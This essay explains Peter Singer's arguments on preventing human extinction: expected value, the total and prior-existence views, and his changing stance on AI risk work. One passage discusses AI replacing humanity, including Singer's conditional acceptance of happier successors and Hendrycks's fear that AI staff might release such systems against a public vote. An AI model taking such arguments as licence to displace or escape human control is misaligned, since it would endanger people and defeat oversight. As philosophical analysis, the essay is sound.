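# Peter Singer on human extinction, effective altruism and AI risk

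## The case Singer made for preventing human extinction

Peter Singer is an Australian moral philosopher, born in Melbourne in 1946, who taught bioethics at Princeton University for 25 years. He is a utilitarian, meaning he judges an act by how it affects everyone's well-being. In the essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he asked readers to imagine a small child drowning in a pond. He asked why most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save that child, while so few give a similar sum to save a distant child from poverty. His book *Animal Liberation* (1975) extended equal consideration to animals, and many people credit it with starting the modern animal rights movement. On the *About Me* page of his website, Singer says he focuses on people in extreme poverty, though he counts "reducing the risks of future catastrophes" among the ways of doing the most good.

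Both works helped to start effective altruism, a movement based on the view that people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Its followers compare charities by results, and some choose a career for the money it lets them give away. In *The Most Good You Can Do*, his book about the movement, Singer (2015) writes that effective altruists do not discount suffering because it happens in another country or to people of another race, and generally do not discount it because the victim is an animal. Anyone who accepts this will soon have to ask whether suffering matters less because it is distant in time.

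Extinction risk is the chance that the human species dies out, from any cause. Existential risk is a wider notion. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies the term to threats that would end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or would permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. The second kind of threat includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if some people survive. The two notions are closely related, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that scholars who study the risk of human extinction frequently discuss existential risk as well. Longtermism, a word philosophers coined some years after Singer first wrote on the subject with colleagues, is the view that improving the long-term future, including by preventing extinction, is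 a key moral priority of our time.

These arguments rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives. The case for preventing extinction consists largely of multiplying a very small probability by a very large value.

### The 2013 essay

In August 2013 Singer published a short essay, *Preventing human extinction*, with the philosopher Nick Beckstead and Singer's former student Matt Wage. Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) begin with a hazard that scientists understand well, the impact of a large asteroid. They put the odds of an extinction-sized impact this century at about one in a million. That is one every hundred million years, which fits reasonably well with the last one, about 65 million years ago. They then list bio-engineered diseases, nuclear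 war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as other threats.

Singer and his co-authors argue that even odds of one in a million can be worth taking seriously. No sane person, they point out, would ignore a nuclear reactor because its chance of meltdown was only 1 in 1,000. They measure a risk by multiplying the probability of the bad outcome by how bad it would be. If extinction is bad enough, even a very small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal, provided the cost is acceptable.

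Singer and his two co-authors next argue that people can probably reduce the risk of extinction further by doing more of what they already do. Governments have scaled back their nuclear arsenals, built bunkers and set up disease surveillance, and astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth. This is a fair inference for asteroids and pandemics, where the extra work is of a familiar kind, but it applies poorly to dangerous future technologies. The measures they propose include better bunkers, lower greenhouse emissions and nuclear non-proliferation, and only their general call to strengthen world institutions is relevant to a technology that does not yet exist. They acknowledged that they knew of no systematic comparison of strategies and that finding specific projects to support was a substantial challenge, and they recommended more research as a reasonable first step.

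The essay does not mention AI, although Bostrom, writing at about the same time, listed machine intelligence with biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology among the likely sources of significant existential risk. He also argued that most of the danger comes from human activity, and that natural hazards such as asteroids add very little because humanity has already survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. The essay's one numerical example is therefore of a kind of risk that Bostrom considered comparatively small.

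Most of the essay is about how bad extinction would be. Billions of people would probably die painfully, but the authors think the worst part by far is that no later generations would exist. Their example is the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano that may have brought humans close to extinction about 70,000 years ago. Some 3,000 generations and 100 billion people have lived since then. If the eruption had killed everyone, the deaths it caused would seem trivial next to the loss of all those later lives and everything people have achieved since. The thought experiment doesn't depend on whether Toba really brought humans close to extinction.

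The argument needs two premises, one moral and one factual. The first is that bringing a happy person into existence does some good, which Beckstead and colleagues defend at length and some philosophers deny. The second is that future lives will on the whole be worth living. Beckstead and colleagues base this on the moral and intellectual progress of the last couple of centuries. They see every reason to hope that this progress will continue, but they don't prove that it will.

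They did not conclude that donors should move their money. They listed, but expressly set aside, the questions of how high a priority preventing extinction should be, how much to spend on it and where it ranks against helping the global poor. They also left open whether the best protection against extinction might be to improve the lives of people alive today, who could then deal with the problem themselves.

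### How large the loss would be

The essay describes the size of the future only as "an astronomically large number of generations", whereas Bostrom gives a figure. Before him, in 1984, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. Beckstead and colleagues use the same two facts, in nearly the same words.

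Bostrom calculates that if at least a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, the planet will support 10^18 person-years, or 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) lives of about a hundred years each. This is his most conservative estimate because it leaves out space travel and minds running on computers. If humans settle the reachable universe, he estimates at least 10^34 years of human life. With computer-based minds, he estimates the equivalent of 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

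On the lowest count, 10^16 lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (one in a hundred million) would save an expected 100 million lives. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He does not treat the rule as absolute, and he acknowledges that theories which add up value across lives have unsolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. He also states that the calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Someone who rejects the last assumption can accept his estimates of how many people could live and still reject his conclusion.

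### The 2015 chapter

Singer published *The Most Good You Can Do* in April 2015 and gave its last chapter the same title as the essay, "Preventing Human Extinction". He again starts with asteroids, then covers other possible causes of extinction, including nuclear war, climate change, catastrophic viruses and, this time, AI.

Singer also suggests in the chapter that protection against asteroids might cost about $1 million per life saved, a sum he calls "relatively modest". American agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency value a life at between $6 million and $9.1 million when they decide which safety rules are worth having. In a review of *The Most Good You Can Do*, the philosopher and attorney Gail Merten (2016) objects that Singer himself says early in the book that mosquito nets can save a child from malaria for as little as $2,500. Asteroid protection would cost 400 times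 as much per life. She is right about the comparison. Asteroid defence passes a regulator's test on present lives alone, but it can compete with the best charities only if future lives are counted too, and Singer brings these in over the following pages.

Singer treats AI differently from the other dangers. He observes that the evolution of superior intelligence in humans was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans. Whether it was good from an impartial standpoint depends on whether human life is positive enough to offset the suffering people have inflicted on animals, and on whether life will get better for both. He notes that Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, not human beings as such. If another form of conscious intelligent life replaced our species, that would be "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". Even if the machines killed every living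 human, those deaths would be a very small part of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom have in mind. On this reasoning, whether advanced AI would promote the well-being of all sentient beings, including itself, matters more than whether it is friendly to humans.

That is a real departure from the tone of 2013, when the three authors mourned the loss of "human beings living rich and fulfilling lives", but it follows from the same premises. If the value lies in good experiences and not in membership of a species, then machines that have good experiences can carry it on. This depends on the machines being conscious. If they felt nothing, the future would lack that value however intelligent they were, and the full loss would count against AI. Singer's passage is therefore no argument for ignoring AI risk, but it implies that the outcome to fear most is the replacement of humans by machines that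 aren't conscious.

Merten's more basic complaint is that Singer takes the badness of extinction for granted for most of the chapter. She cites his own figure of 9.1 billion animals raised and slaughtered for food each year in the United States and wonders whether a planet with so much suffering is worth saving. She adds that a better species might evolve after us, as ours did after the dinosaurs, which Bostrom also calls conceivable. Singer had seen the problem of animal suffering, since in his passage on AI he makes the value of human survival depend on how animals fare.

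Singer's conclusion is not very firm. According to Merten, the final paragraph recommends causes such as ending factory farming and educating and empowering women, because they help sentient beings now and also lower the chance of extinction through climate change, viruses or nuclear war. Singer does not include AI among the dangers he expects this work to reduce. According to a hostile review of *The Most Good You Can Do* from Philanthropy Roundtable, an American network of donors, Singer's calculations make extinction prevention the most effective giving imaginable, but he "backs away from this with the help of common sense". The criticism has some merit, because if the large numbers are sound, it would be a lucky coincidence for the causes with the greatest present benefits to also be the best protection against extinction.

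Singer was also cautious because he was less sure how people could reduce some of the risks. In an interview with Dylan Matthews about the book, he said that asteroids come with "a reasonably compelling story" about how to reduce the risk, but that he found this less clear for some other threats. Much of the work on asteroids is already complete, however. According to *Asteroid Detection*, a survey of the field by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, NASA reports that it has identified every near-Earth asteroid larger than 10 kilometres, the size that scientists blame for the end of the dinosaurs.

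### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration that neither Singer nor Bostrom makes. If only the 8 billion people now alive matter, the essay's one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. If the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's lowest count matter equally, the same risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

Suppose a programme could eliminate this risk for $1 billion. At Singer's figure of $2,500 per life saved, spending the same money on mosquito nets would save 400,000 children.

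| Who counts | Expected lives saved by the programme | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| Future lives too, at a tenth of the weight | about 1 billion | about $1 |
| Future lives too, at full weight | about 10 billion | about 10 cents |

The nets do better than the asteroid programme by a factor of fifty in the first row and worse by a factor of 25,000 in the last. The rows differ only in who counts, with the same asteroid, programme and nets in each.

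Even on the figures in the first row, the programme is not a waste of money. At the lower of the two American valuations, $6 million a life, preventing 8,000 expected deaths is worth $48 billion. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports it. Whether a donor should put preventing extinction ahead of fighting malaria does depend on whether future people count, but that is a harder test than whether a government should spend anything on preventing extinction.

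The bottom row also depends on an unstated assumption about how long humanity will survive. Merten objects that money spent on stopping an asteroid saves nobody if a nuclear war comes first, just as doctors do not spend heavily on a slow cancer in a patient whose heart is about to fail. The objection is stronger than she makes it. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, there would be about 10 billion future lives instead of 10^16, and a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of about 10,000 of them. The programme would then save a life for roughly $55,000, and the nets would again save lives for less money. The enormous figure holds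 only if future people count and the danger falls to a very low level and stays there.

The middle row comes from a concession that Singer had already made. He and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek wrote *The point of view of the universe* (2014), a book on the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In it they consider a reader who doubts that merely possible people matter but admits that he could be mistaken, and who therefore gives a possible future life 10 per cent of the value of a present one. They argue that so many lives are at stake that reducing extinction risk will often remain highly cost-effective, provided people have some understanding of what will reduce it. On Bostrom's count, the weight could drop much further, to about one twenty-five-thousandth of a present life, before the nets became more cost-effective than the billion-dollar programme.

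## What future people count for in Singer's ethics

In Singer's ethics, how much a life that has not yet begun counts depends on what he thinks is good and whose good he thinks we must consider when we act. He changed his mind about what is good while working on the 2014 book about Sidgwick. Since the 1970s, he has been unsure whose good counts.

### From preferences to pleasure

For much of his career Singer was a preference utilitarian: he thought the right act was the one that best satisfied the preferences of everyone it affected. He took this view from R. M. Hare, his supervisor at Oxford. Hare held that moral judgements are prescriptions, which, like commands, are neither true nor false. But he argued that a person who says "ought" must be willing to prescribe the same thing whoever's position they were in. That requires taking on everyone's preferences as if they were their own, and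 adding those up gives preference utilitarianism.

In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019), *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, Singer explained why he gave this up. Anyone could escape Hare's argument by declining to use words such as "ought" and "good", and Hare couldn't show that this was irrational. Singer tried for years to repair the theory and abandoned it about 15 years before the interview. He credits the change to Derek Parfit, who argued in *On What Matters* that there are objective moral truths, and to some extent to Thomas Nagel. Once Singer thought that things could be good whether or not anybody preferred them, he had less reason to start from preferences, some of which he considered crazy. Working on Sidgwick with de Lazari-Radek helped persuade him of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces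 the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering, counting every sentient being. He says it is the most defensible view he knows, though he isn't fully convinced that it is true.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), Singer retold an example from Hare to the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose an ancient Roman had carved on his tombstone a wish for an oil lamp to burn there forever. Hare, a preference utilitarian, thought this gave a passer-by some reason to light one. A hedonist sees no such reason, except that the living may like to know that others will respect their wishes. Extinction would frustrate a great many preferences, including those of dead people who hoped their descendants would carry on, but it would not frustrate the preferences of people never conceived, because they have none. A hedonist values conscious experience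 itself, so to a hedonist a future with no one in it seems to lack a great deal of good.

Hedonism does not determine whether possible people count, though. A hedonist can still hold that only the pleasures of people who exist, or will exist anyway, should guide a decision. When Wiblin suggested that Singer had moved towards counting possible people at about the time he became a hedonist, Singer disagreed and said his position on population had not changed much.

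### Why the date of a life does not matter

Singer's refusal to discount the future, except for uncertainty, comes from Sidgwick, who looked for moral truths that are self-evident on reflection. The most important of these for Singer is that the good of one being matters as much as the similar good of any other. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this rules out giving someone's good less weight because they are a stranger, belong to another race or species, or live in a future century.

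Singer offers an evolutionary explanation for why most people feel less concern for the distant future. In a 2023 podcast, *Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Walker asked him why anyone should trust Sidgwick's axiom over the equally natural thought that one's own interests come first. Singer answered that natural selection would favour creatures who put themselves and their children first, whether or not that was rational, but would hardly favour concern for unrelated strangers. He therefore placed the burden of proof on defenders of self-interest. Walker objected that impartiality might also have spread because it helped large societies to cooperate. Singer replied that selection needs variants that die out, and that no rival versions of humanity have died out for lack of impartiality. He made a similar argument about time in *Peter Singer*, a *New York Times* interview with Marchese (2024).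 He said our ancestors had no strong intuitions about the distant future because they could do nothing about it. People now have more influence over whether there will be a human future, so he is inclined not to trust the old intuitions.

The two kinds of discount can produce similar numbers. If a life lost importance at 1 per cent a year simply for being later, a life 500 years from now would count for about 1/145 as much as a present one, and all future years together would count for roughly as much as a hundred years like this one. The billion-year future in the argument about extinction would lose almost all its weight. If each year instead brought a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the arithmetic would be nearly the same, but the discount would reflect a danger, and anyone who reduced the danger would make the future count for more. A discount for uncertainty can also differ from one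 act to another, depending on how well people understand what the act will do.

Marchese asked Singer whether someone who could put out a fire in the yard should instead keep developing a fire retardant that might save millions later. Singer said they should put out the fire, because they could be highly confident that this would do good, and they could return to the retardant the next day. If he could be certain that an act would reduce more suffering a thousand years from now than anything he could do for the present, he would think it right.

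### The total view and the prior existence view

According to the total view, a world is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding happy lives makes it better. Singer calls the main alternative the prior existence view, which counts only beings who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose. If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, the total view would count the loss of all later generations, but the prior existence view would count only the harm to those alive.

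The prior existence view fits the common thought that morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people. But it runs into trouble because most large choices affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* illustrates this difficulty, which Parfit called the non-identity problem, with a woman who could postpone her pregnancy and have a different, better-off child. Most people think she should wait. But each child's existence depends on her choice, so a view that counts only people who will exist anyway gives her no reason to wait for the child's sake. Policies on energy or public health also change when couples conceive, and therefore which children they have. After a few generations, the prior existence view would cover hardly anyone, because almost everyone's existence would depend on which policy was chosen.

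In the 1970s Singer tried to defend something close to this view in "A Utilitarian Population Policy", a paper in *Ethics and Population*, edited by the philosopher Michael Bayles. Parfit's reply in the same book, *On doing the best for our children* (1976), set out the difficulties that he thought Singer and the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson still faced.

One way to rescue the view is to compare equal numbers of people instead of tracking particular individuals. If one policy leads to a billion people and another to two billion, we would compare the billion in the smaller population with the best-off billion in the larger. Parfit examined a principle like this and a variant that uses a fixed core of people, and found that both give circular rankings.

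| Outcome | Number of people | Well-being of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 5 |
| B | 1 billion, and a further 1 billion | 6, and 1 |
| C | 2 billion | 4 |

B ranks above A because its best-off billion people are at 6 rather than 5. C ranks above B because the two populations are the same size, so everyone counts, and C has the higher total. But A ranks above C because a billion people at 5 are better off than any billion at 4. Whichever outcome a government picks, the principle ranks another above it. Fixing the comparison at one billion people for all three outcomes removes the cycle, but then B ranks above C when A is available and below C when A isn't.

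Singer told Wiblin and colleagues that Parfit's criticism was "devastating" and that he could not adequately answer it. He more or less dropped his alternative and has been uncertain ever since. He is sympathetic to the total view because it is coherent and consistent and he has nothing better to offer, but he recognizes that endorsing it more strongly would have unwelcome consequences.

### The repugnant conclusion

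If only the total matters, a large enough increase in the number of lives can always make up for a loss in their quality. Ten billion people who each have a well-being of 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people who each have a well-being of 1, so that their lives are barely worth living, have twice that total, so the total view ranks their world higher. Parfit named this result the repugnant conclusion. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, he compares the second world to a vast heap of milk bottles that each contain a single drop but together hold more milk than any other collection.

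In 2019 Singer was "somewhat inclined" to think that we may have to accept this result. The choice is strange, and he doubts that our intuitions are reliable in such cases. When Marchese put the same result to him in 2024, he said it was not his clear view and that he was still somewhat open-minded. He could add that almost everyone accepts some trade of quality for quantity. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, observes that nearly anyone would prefer our world of eight billion people to a world with one person who was slightly happier than our average. It adds that the total view need not favour a larger population in practice, since crowding may lower the quality of life.

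The repugnant conclusion weakens the total view more than it weakens the case against extinction. It compares one population with another, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Someone could hold that adding a life improves the world only if that life is well above the level of barely worth living, and so avoid ranking the two trillion higher. If future lives are as good as Singer hopes, that person would still consider extinction an enormous loss.

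Other philosophers reach the same verdict without adding up lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes a view on which humanity is itself valuable, and people have reason to conserve it as they might other valuable things. Singer cannot easily use this argument, because he denies owing any loyalty to his species.

### Whether existence can be a benefit

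In the 2013 essay on extinction, Beckstead and colleagues don't mention the total view by name, but they respond to the objection that never existing cannot be bad for people who never exist. They begin with a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will have several painful diseases and die very young. Conceiving now would be bad for that child, so existence can harm. If it could harm but never help, they argue, having children would always be wrong, because every child runs some risk of a miserable life and no possible benefit to the child could make up for that risk. Since most people will not accept this, Beckstead and colleagues conclude that existence can also benefit someone, and that bringing happy future generations into being can be good.

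Those who think the cases differ can appeal to Narveson (1967), who argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that a utilitarian's duties rest solely on how our actions affect other people, so every duty must be for some person's sake. If the woman conceives the sick child, that child suffers, and she should have waited for the child's sake. But nobody misses out if a couple decide against having a happy child. A reader who commented on the essay made the same point, writing that future generations "have nothing to lose" while living creatures have everything to lose. Someone who accepts this argument can agree that a happy life is good for the person who has it, while denying that this gives anyone a reason to create that person.

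The reply also answers the point about parents, because the joys in a life might cancel out its sufferings without counting as a reason to start that life. Ordinary parents would then do nothing wrong, since they can expect the good in their child's life to outweigh the bad, and neither would childless couples. On this view, Beckstead and colleagues have shown that happiness counts for something in decisions about having children, but not that it is a loss when a happy life never begins.

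This view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a couple could have no child, a fairly happy child or a very happy child. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then the two children should be equally good choices, which is hard to believe. A defender has to say that "neither better nor worse" does not mean "equally good". That is a possible position, but it gives up much of the tidiness in comparing populations that drew Singer to the total view.

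The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts the conclusion that the essay treats as absurd. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. Since every life contains some pain, never existing has an advantage over any life on his view. He concludes that having children is wrong and that it would be better if humanity died out by ceasing to have them.

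The three authors reject this mainly because it seems plainly false that happy parents do wrong by having happy children. This appeal to intuition may be sound, but Singer has suggested setting intuition aside when it counts against the total view, so he needs a reason to trust it here. He could say that having children is a familiar choice and that choosing between worlds with trillions of people is not. But evolution would have given us a favourable view of having children whether or not it was justified, so by the test he applied to self-interest, this intuition should be among the first we suspect.

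### The answers of 2019 and 2024

In 2019 Singer accepted the argument for longtermism without settling these questions. He told Wiblin and colleagues that even if he is uncertain about the total view, he has to give it significant weight, and that over a billion years the number of lives is so vast that "the expected utility becomes very great". This resembles the 10 per cent concession of 2014, except that the fraction is now a degree of belief. If someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the total view is right, and uses Bostrom's lowest count of 10^16 future lives, the expected loss from extinction is 100 trillion lives, about 12,500 times the number of people alive today.

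Singer sounded different in November 2024, when Marchese asked him about longtermism. He said it was still an open question whether it is as bad for a happy being never to exist as for an existing being to lose a happy life. He said extinction would be a tragic loss, but he could not say how it compared with tragedies that might happen to a billion people now, and he thought it could be reasonable to focus on the present.

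Singer's opinion of the total view may not have changed between these two interviews, since he was uncertain about it both times, but he draws different conclusions from that uncertainty. By his 2019 reasoning, extinction is an enormous expected loss even if the total view is only an open question, so its being open cannot be a reason to leave future lives out. The two statements are compatible only if he had another reason in 2024, and he does give one, which is that we can have greater confidence in what we do for the present. He had also expressed practical doubts in 2019. But on the figures above, those doubts would have to reduce the value of work on extinction by a factor of thousands to make the statements compatible.

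He may also have become warier of multiplying small probabilities by huge values. In May 2023 Cowen described to him a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second, equally happy Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the one we have. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent, but someone who played ten rounds at double or nothing would have only about a one in 840 chance of ending up with any Earth. Singer called this a "somewhat baffling problem" for maximising expected utility and did not claim to solve it. In an online question session in July 2024, a reader asked him how far to follow expected value towards conclusions such as the astronomical importance of existential risk. He said he had no good answer and that his own response was more pragmatic than principled. If this wariness explains his caution to Marchese, he has begun to doubt the method he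 relied on in 2019, though he has not said so.

In the July 2024 session, a reader also asked Singer whether moral uncertainty affected his decisions and whether he gave credence to rival moral theories. Singer said that in practice he did not. He gave the example of torturing a terrorist's child to find a nuclear bomb, where he could not see how a ban on torture could hold. This is consistent with what he said in 2019. Singer gives almost no credence to absolute prohibitions, so they barely affect the sum. He gives real credence to both the total view and its rivals, which disagree about whose happiness a utilitarian should count.

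### Replacement by happier minds

Singer observed about AI in 2015 that if happiness is what counts, it need not be human happiness. Cowen later tested this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which aliens arrive who would be happier on Earth than we are but may eliminate us. When Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one."

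Singer attached three conditions. The aliens must know how to make the world better for everyone, give full weight to human interests, and have correctly concluded that humans must go. Cowen then supposed that the aliens might not be wise, only happier, with less stress and depression. Singer still sided with them, because their interest would then coincide with the general good. He said a person can be loyal to a football team without thinking it deserves to win, but that this was not a game. He would not know what to do if human and alien happiness had no common measure and he could not fall back on overall happiness.

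Cowen also asked whether extinction would be less of a tragedy if there were many intelligent aliens too far away ever to meet us. Singer said the loss would be the same. This is consistent with his willingness to let aliens take our place. The distant aliens would be happy whether or not we died out, so their happiness doesn't offset the loss. The invaders' happiness on Earth does offset it, because it depends on our being gone. Singer also thinks a universe with no minds at all is special only because nobody could repopulate it, whereas a few survivors could.

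AI makes the case less far-fetched, if the machines are conscious. In 2023 Singer agreed with Cowen that the language models of the time were not conscious. In June 2025 he discussed successors to humanity with Daniel Faggella, whose interview series is about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to direct the future. Faggella titled the episode *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*.

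Some people who work on AI safety find this line of thought dangerous. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, argues that utilitarians inside AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. He names Singer in connection with impartiality towards one's family and the moral status of sentient AI, but not as someone who would accept the replacement of humans, for which he cites Carl Shulman and Bostrom. He allows that perhaps none of the utilitarians working on AI would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if forced to choose. If the public voted to keep humans in control, employees who believed that AI systems with utilitarian values would govern better might release those systems anyway and accept some chance that humans would die out. Hendrycks also quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate, which is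 not a survey result, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

Singer's position supports such an employee less than Hendrycks might fear. In the alien case we assume the calculation is correct, but an engineer at an AI company couldn't be sure of that. Singer told Cowen that people who can't be sure of the right outcome should sometimes follow generally accepted rules, and that the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried went wrong by trusting too much in his own ability to get things right. An engineer who overrode a democratic vote because of their own estimate of machine happiness looks likely to be making the same mistake on a far larger scale.

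But this protection lasts only as long as the uncertainty does. If people could show that the machines were conscious and happier, and that the world would be better without us, Singer would have no objection left. Hendrycks would still object, because he prefers Eigenism, a theory that weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. It gives humans a reason to put humanity first, but also to put a neighbour ahead of a stranger overseas, a preference Singer has argued against since 1972.

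## Whether anything useful can be done about AI risk

Spending money to prevent extinction is worthwhile only if it makes extinction less likely, however bad extinction would be. Effective altruists use the word "tractability" for how much further effort can reduce a problem. In an expected-value calculation, tractability is the change in the probability of extinction that a given amount of work would produce. If that change is zero, the size of the future makes no difference. Most of Singer's doubts about work on AI risk concern tractability, though for some years he also thought the risk itself was small.

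Asteroids are Singer's standard example of a tractable risk, because astronomers can estimate the danger and know that the remedy is to find and deflect any on a collision course. In 2013, Beckstead and colleagues thought that some of the methods NASA had analysed, which included a nuclear strike to knock the asteroid off course, would probably work. In Matthews's *Peter Singer interview*, from 2015, Singer suggested better security against bioterrorism, but he found it "very hard to see exactly, at this stage, anyway," what would reduce the risk of a takeover by AI. The qualification "at this stage" is important, because the problem might look different a few years later.

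### How likely and how soon

Over the next few years Singer gave more reasons for thinking AI could wait. In a 2016 column quoted in Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?*, he warned against taking a survey of AI experts too seriously, because only 31 per cent had replied and AI researchers have an incentive to make their field sound momentous. In an interview with Danaylov (2018), *Philosopher Peter Singer on AI, Transhumanism and Ethics*, he guessed that AI capable of taking over was 50 to 100 years away, which "still gives us time to think about that issue". He admitted he had no real knowledge of the subject and was reporting what others said. In another interview he called the chances of such disasters "relatively small" and said people didn't know enough about AI risk to divert money from existing charities. But he also said a 1 per cent risk of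 extinction would definitely be worth acting on.

Oxford Political Review published its reply in August 2019. The article cites a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which experts gave an 18 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Singer's complaint about the response rate is fair, but it doesn't bring the figure below his own threshold. If every expert who ignored the survey had put the chance at zero, the average would still be about 5.6 per cent. The experts who did reply would have to be overstating the danger eighteenfold for the real chance to be 1 per cent, which is possible because they were guessing about a technology nobody had built.

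Singer thinks the date of a harm doesn't matter, so the long wait he expected is not in itself a reason to do less. The article takes him to mean that more time makes a solution more likely, and objects that people who keep putting the problem off will eventually run out of time. Singer could answer that he only wanted to wait for better information. The article's comparison with climate change is harder for him to answer, because he wanted immediate action on climate change even though much of the harm is decades away. His best reply is that greenhouse gases accumulate and people already know how to emit less, so each year of delay does known harm.

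Whether delaying AI safety work is harmful depends on how long that work takes compared with building the AI. The article, following Bostrom, argues that safe superhuman AI is harder to build than the unsafe kind because its makers must solve extra problems. If that is right, and work on both starts at the same time, the unsafe kind will probably come first.

The article also argues that not knowing how to prevent a disaster is a reason to do research, not a reason against it. This is a good reply to Singer, but it doesn't show that the research will succeed. One of the article's two examples of progress is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behavior. This is relevant to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The other example, generative adversarial networks, is mainly a way of producing realistic images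 and other data.

The article names OpenAI as an organisation that donors might support to make AI safe. OpenAI now builds some of the most powerful AI models, so a donor who took this advice may have hastened the danger. This supports Singer's caution better than his own arguments do.

### Early work as insurance

Singer made his fullest case for waiting in December 2019, when he told Wiblin and colleagues it was hard to be confident that anything people did now would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Wiblin suggested that some people were well placed to help, such as officials who set nuclear policy and leading machine learning researchers. Singer agreed about nuclear weapons and thought the same might be true of pandemics. But some of the AI researchers he had talked to thought that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, was still far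 off. He said that if it was another 50 years away, people would know more in 20 or 30 years about how likely it was and how to align it with human values.

This argument has some merit, because researchers who don't know how a machine will work may solve the wrong problem, and money saved now can pay for better-aimed work later. But the plan is safe only if the 50-year timeline is fairly certain. Wiblin pointed out that researchers' forecasts ranged from 10 years to 100, so he wanted at least some people working on safety already, as insurance. He added that those who expected AI soon tended to have more concrete ideas about making it safe, because they had a particular picture of how it would develop.

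A calculation with invented figures shows why such insurance might be worthwhile. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that general AI would arrive within 10 years, and a one in ten chance that it would then kill everyone. If work begun in 2019 would reduce that danger by 1%, it would lower the probability of extinction by one in 10,000. With 7.7 billion people alive at the time, that is 770,000 expected lives saved. Waiting 20 years for better information would save none of them, because the AI would already have arrived.

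Singer accepted Wiblin's point. He said he was in no position to call the people with short forecasts wrong, and that it seemed perfectly reasonable for them to work on avoiding bad consequences. He described this as "a relatively modest kind of investment" and said he worried about AI becoming the public face of the movement. When Arden Koehler, Wiblin's co-host, asked what share of the movement's resources should go to longtermist causes, he said it could be very significant but wouldn't give a percentage. He then named asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as dangers that deserved a lot of money, but did not include AI.

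By the end of 2019 Singer and Wiblin agreed that some people should work on AI safety, and the remaining question was how many. A modest investment is enough if AI is very unlikely to come early, or if more money would achieve little. Singer's only evidence that AI would come late was the opinion of some researchers, and he knew that others disagreed.

### Two statements in May 2023

In their interview for Conversations with Tyler on 25 May 2023, Cowen asked Singer whether there was too much emphasis on existential risk from general AI. Singer said he was no expert on the risk, "but yes, I think there is too much of an emphasis". He suggested that many people in AI simply like this kind of problem, and that aligning a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking, is in some ways more interesting than reducing the suffering of animals in factory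 farms.

That may be true of some researchers, but their reasons for enjoying a problem have no bearing on how serious it is. People can also have motives for ignoring a danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he had resisted thinking about the subject for what he calls "Peter-Singerish reasons", because he might have to face responsibilities he would rather avoid. He had once avoided *Animal Liberation* in the same way, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

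On 30 May, five days after the interview with Cowen, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists Singer as a signatory. The statement holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories include the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not give individual signatories' reasons for signing.

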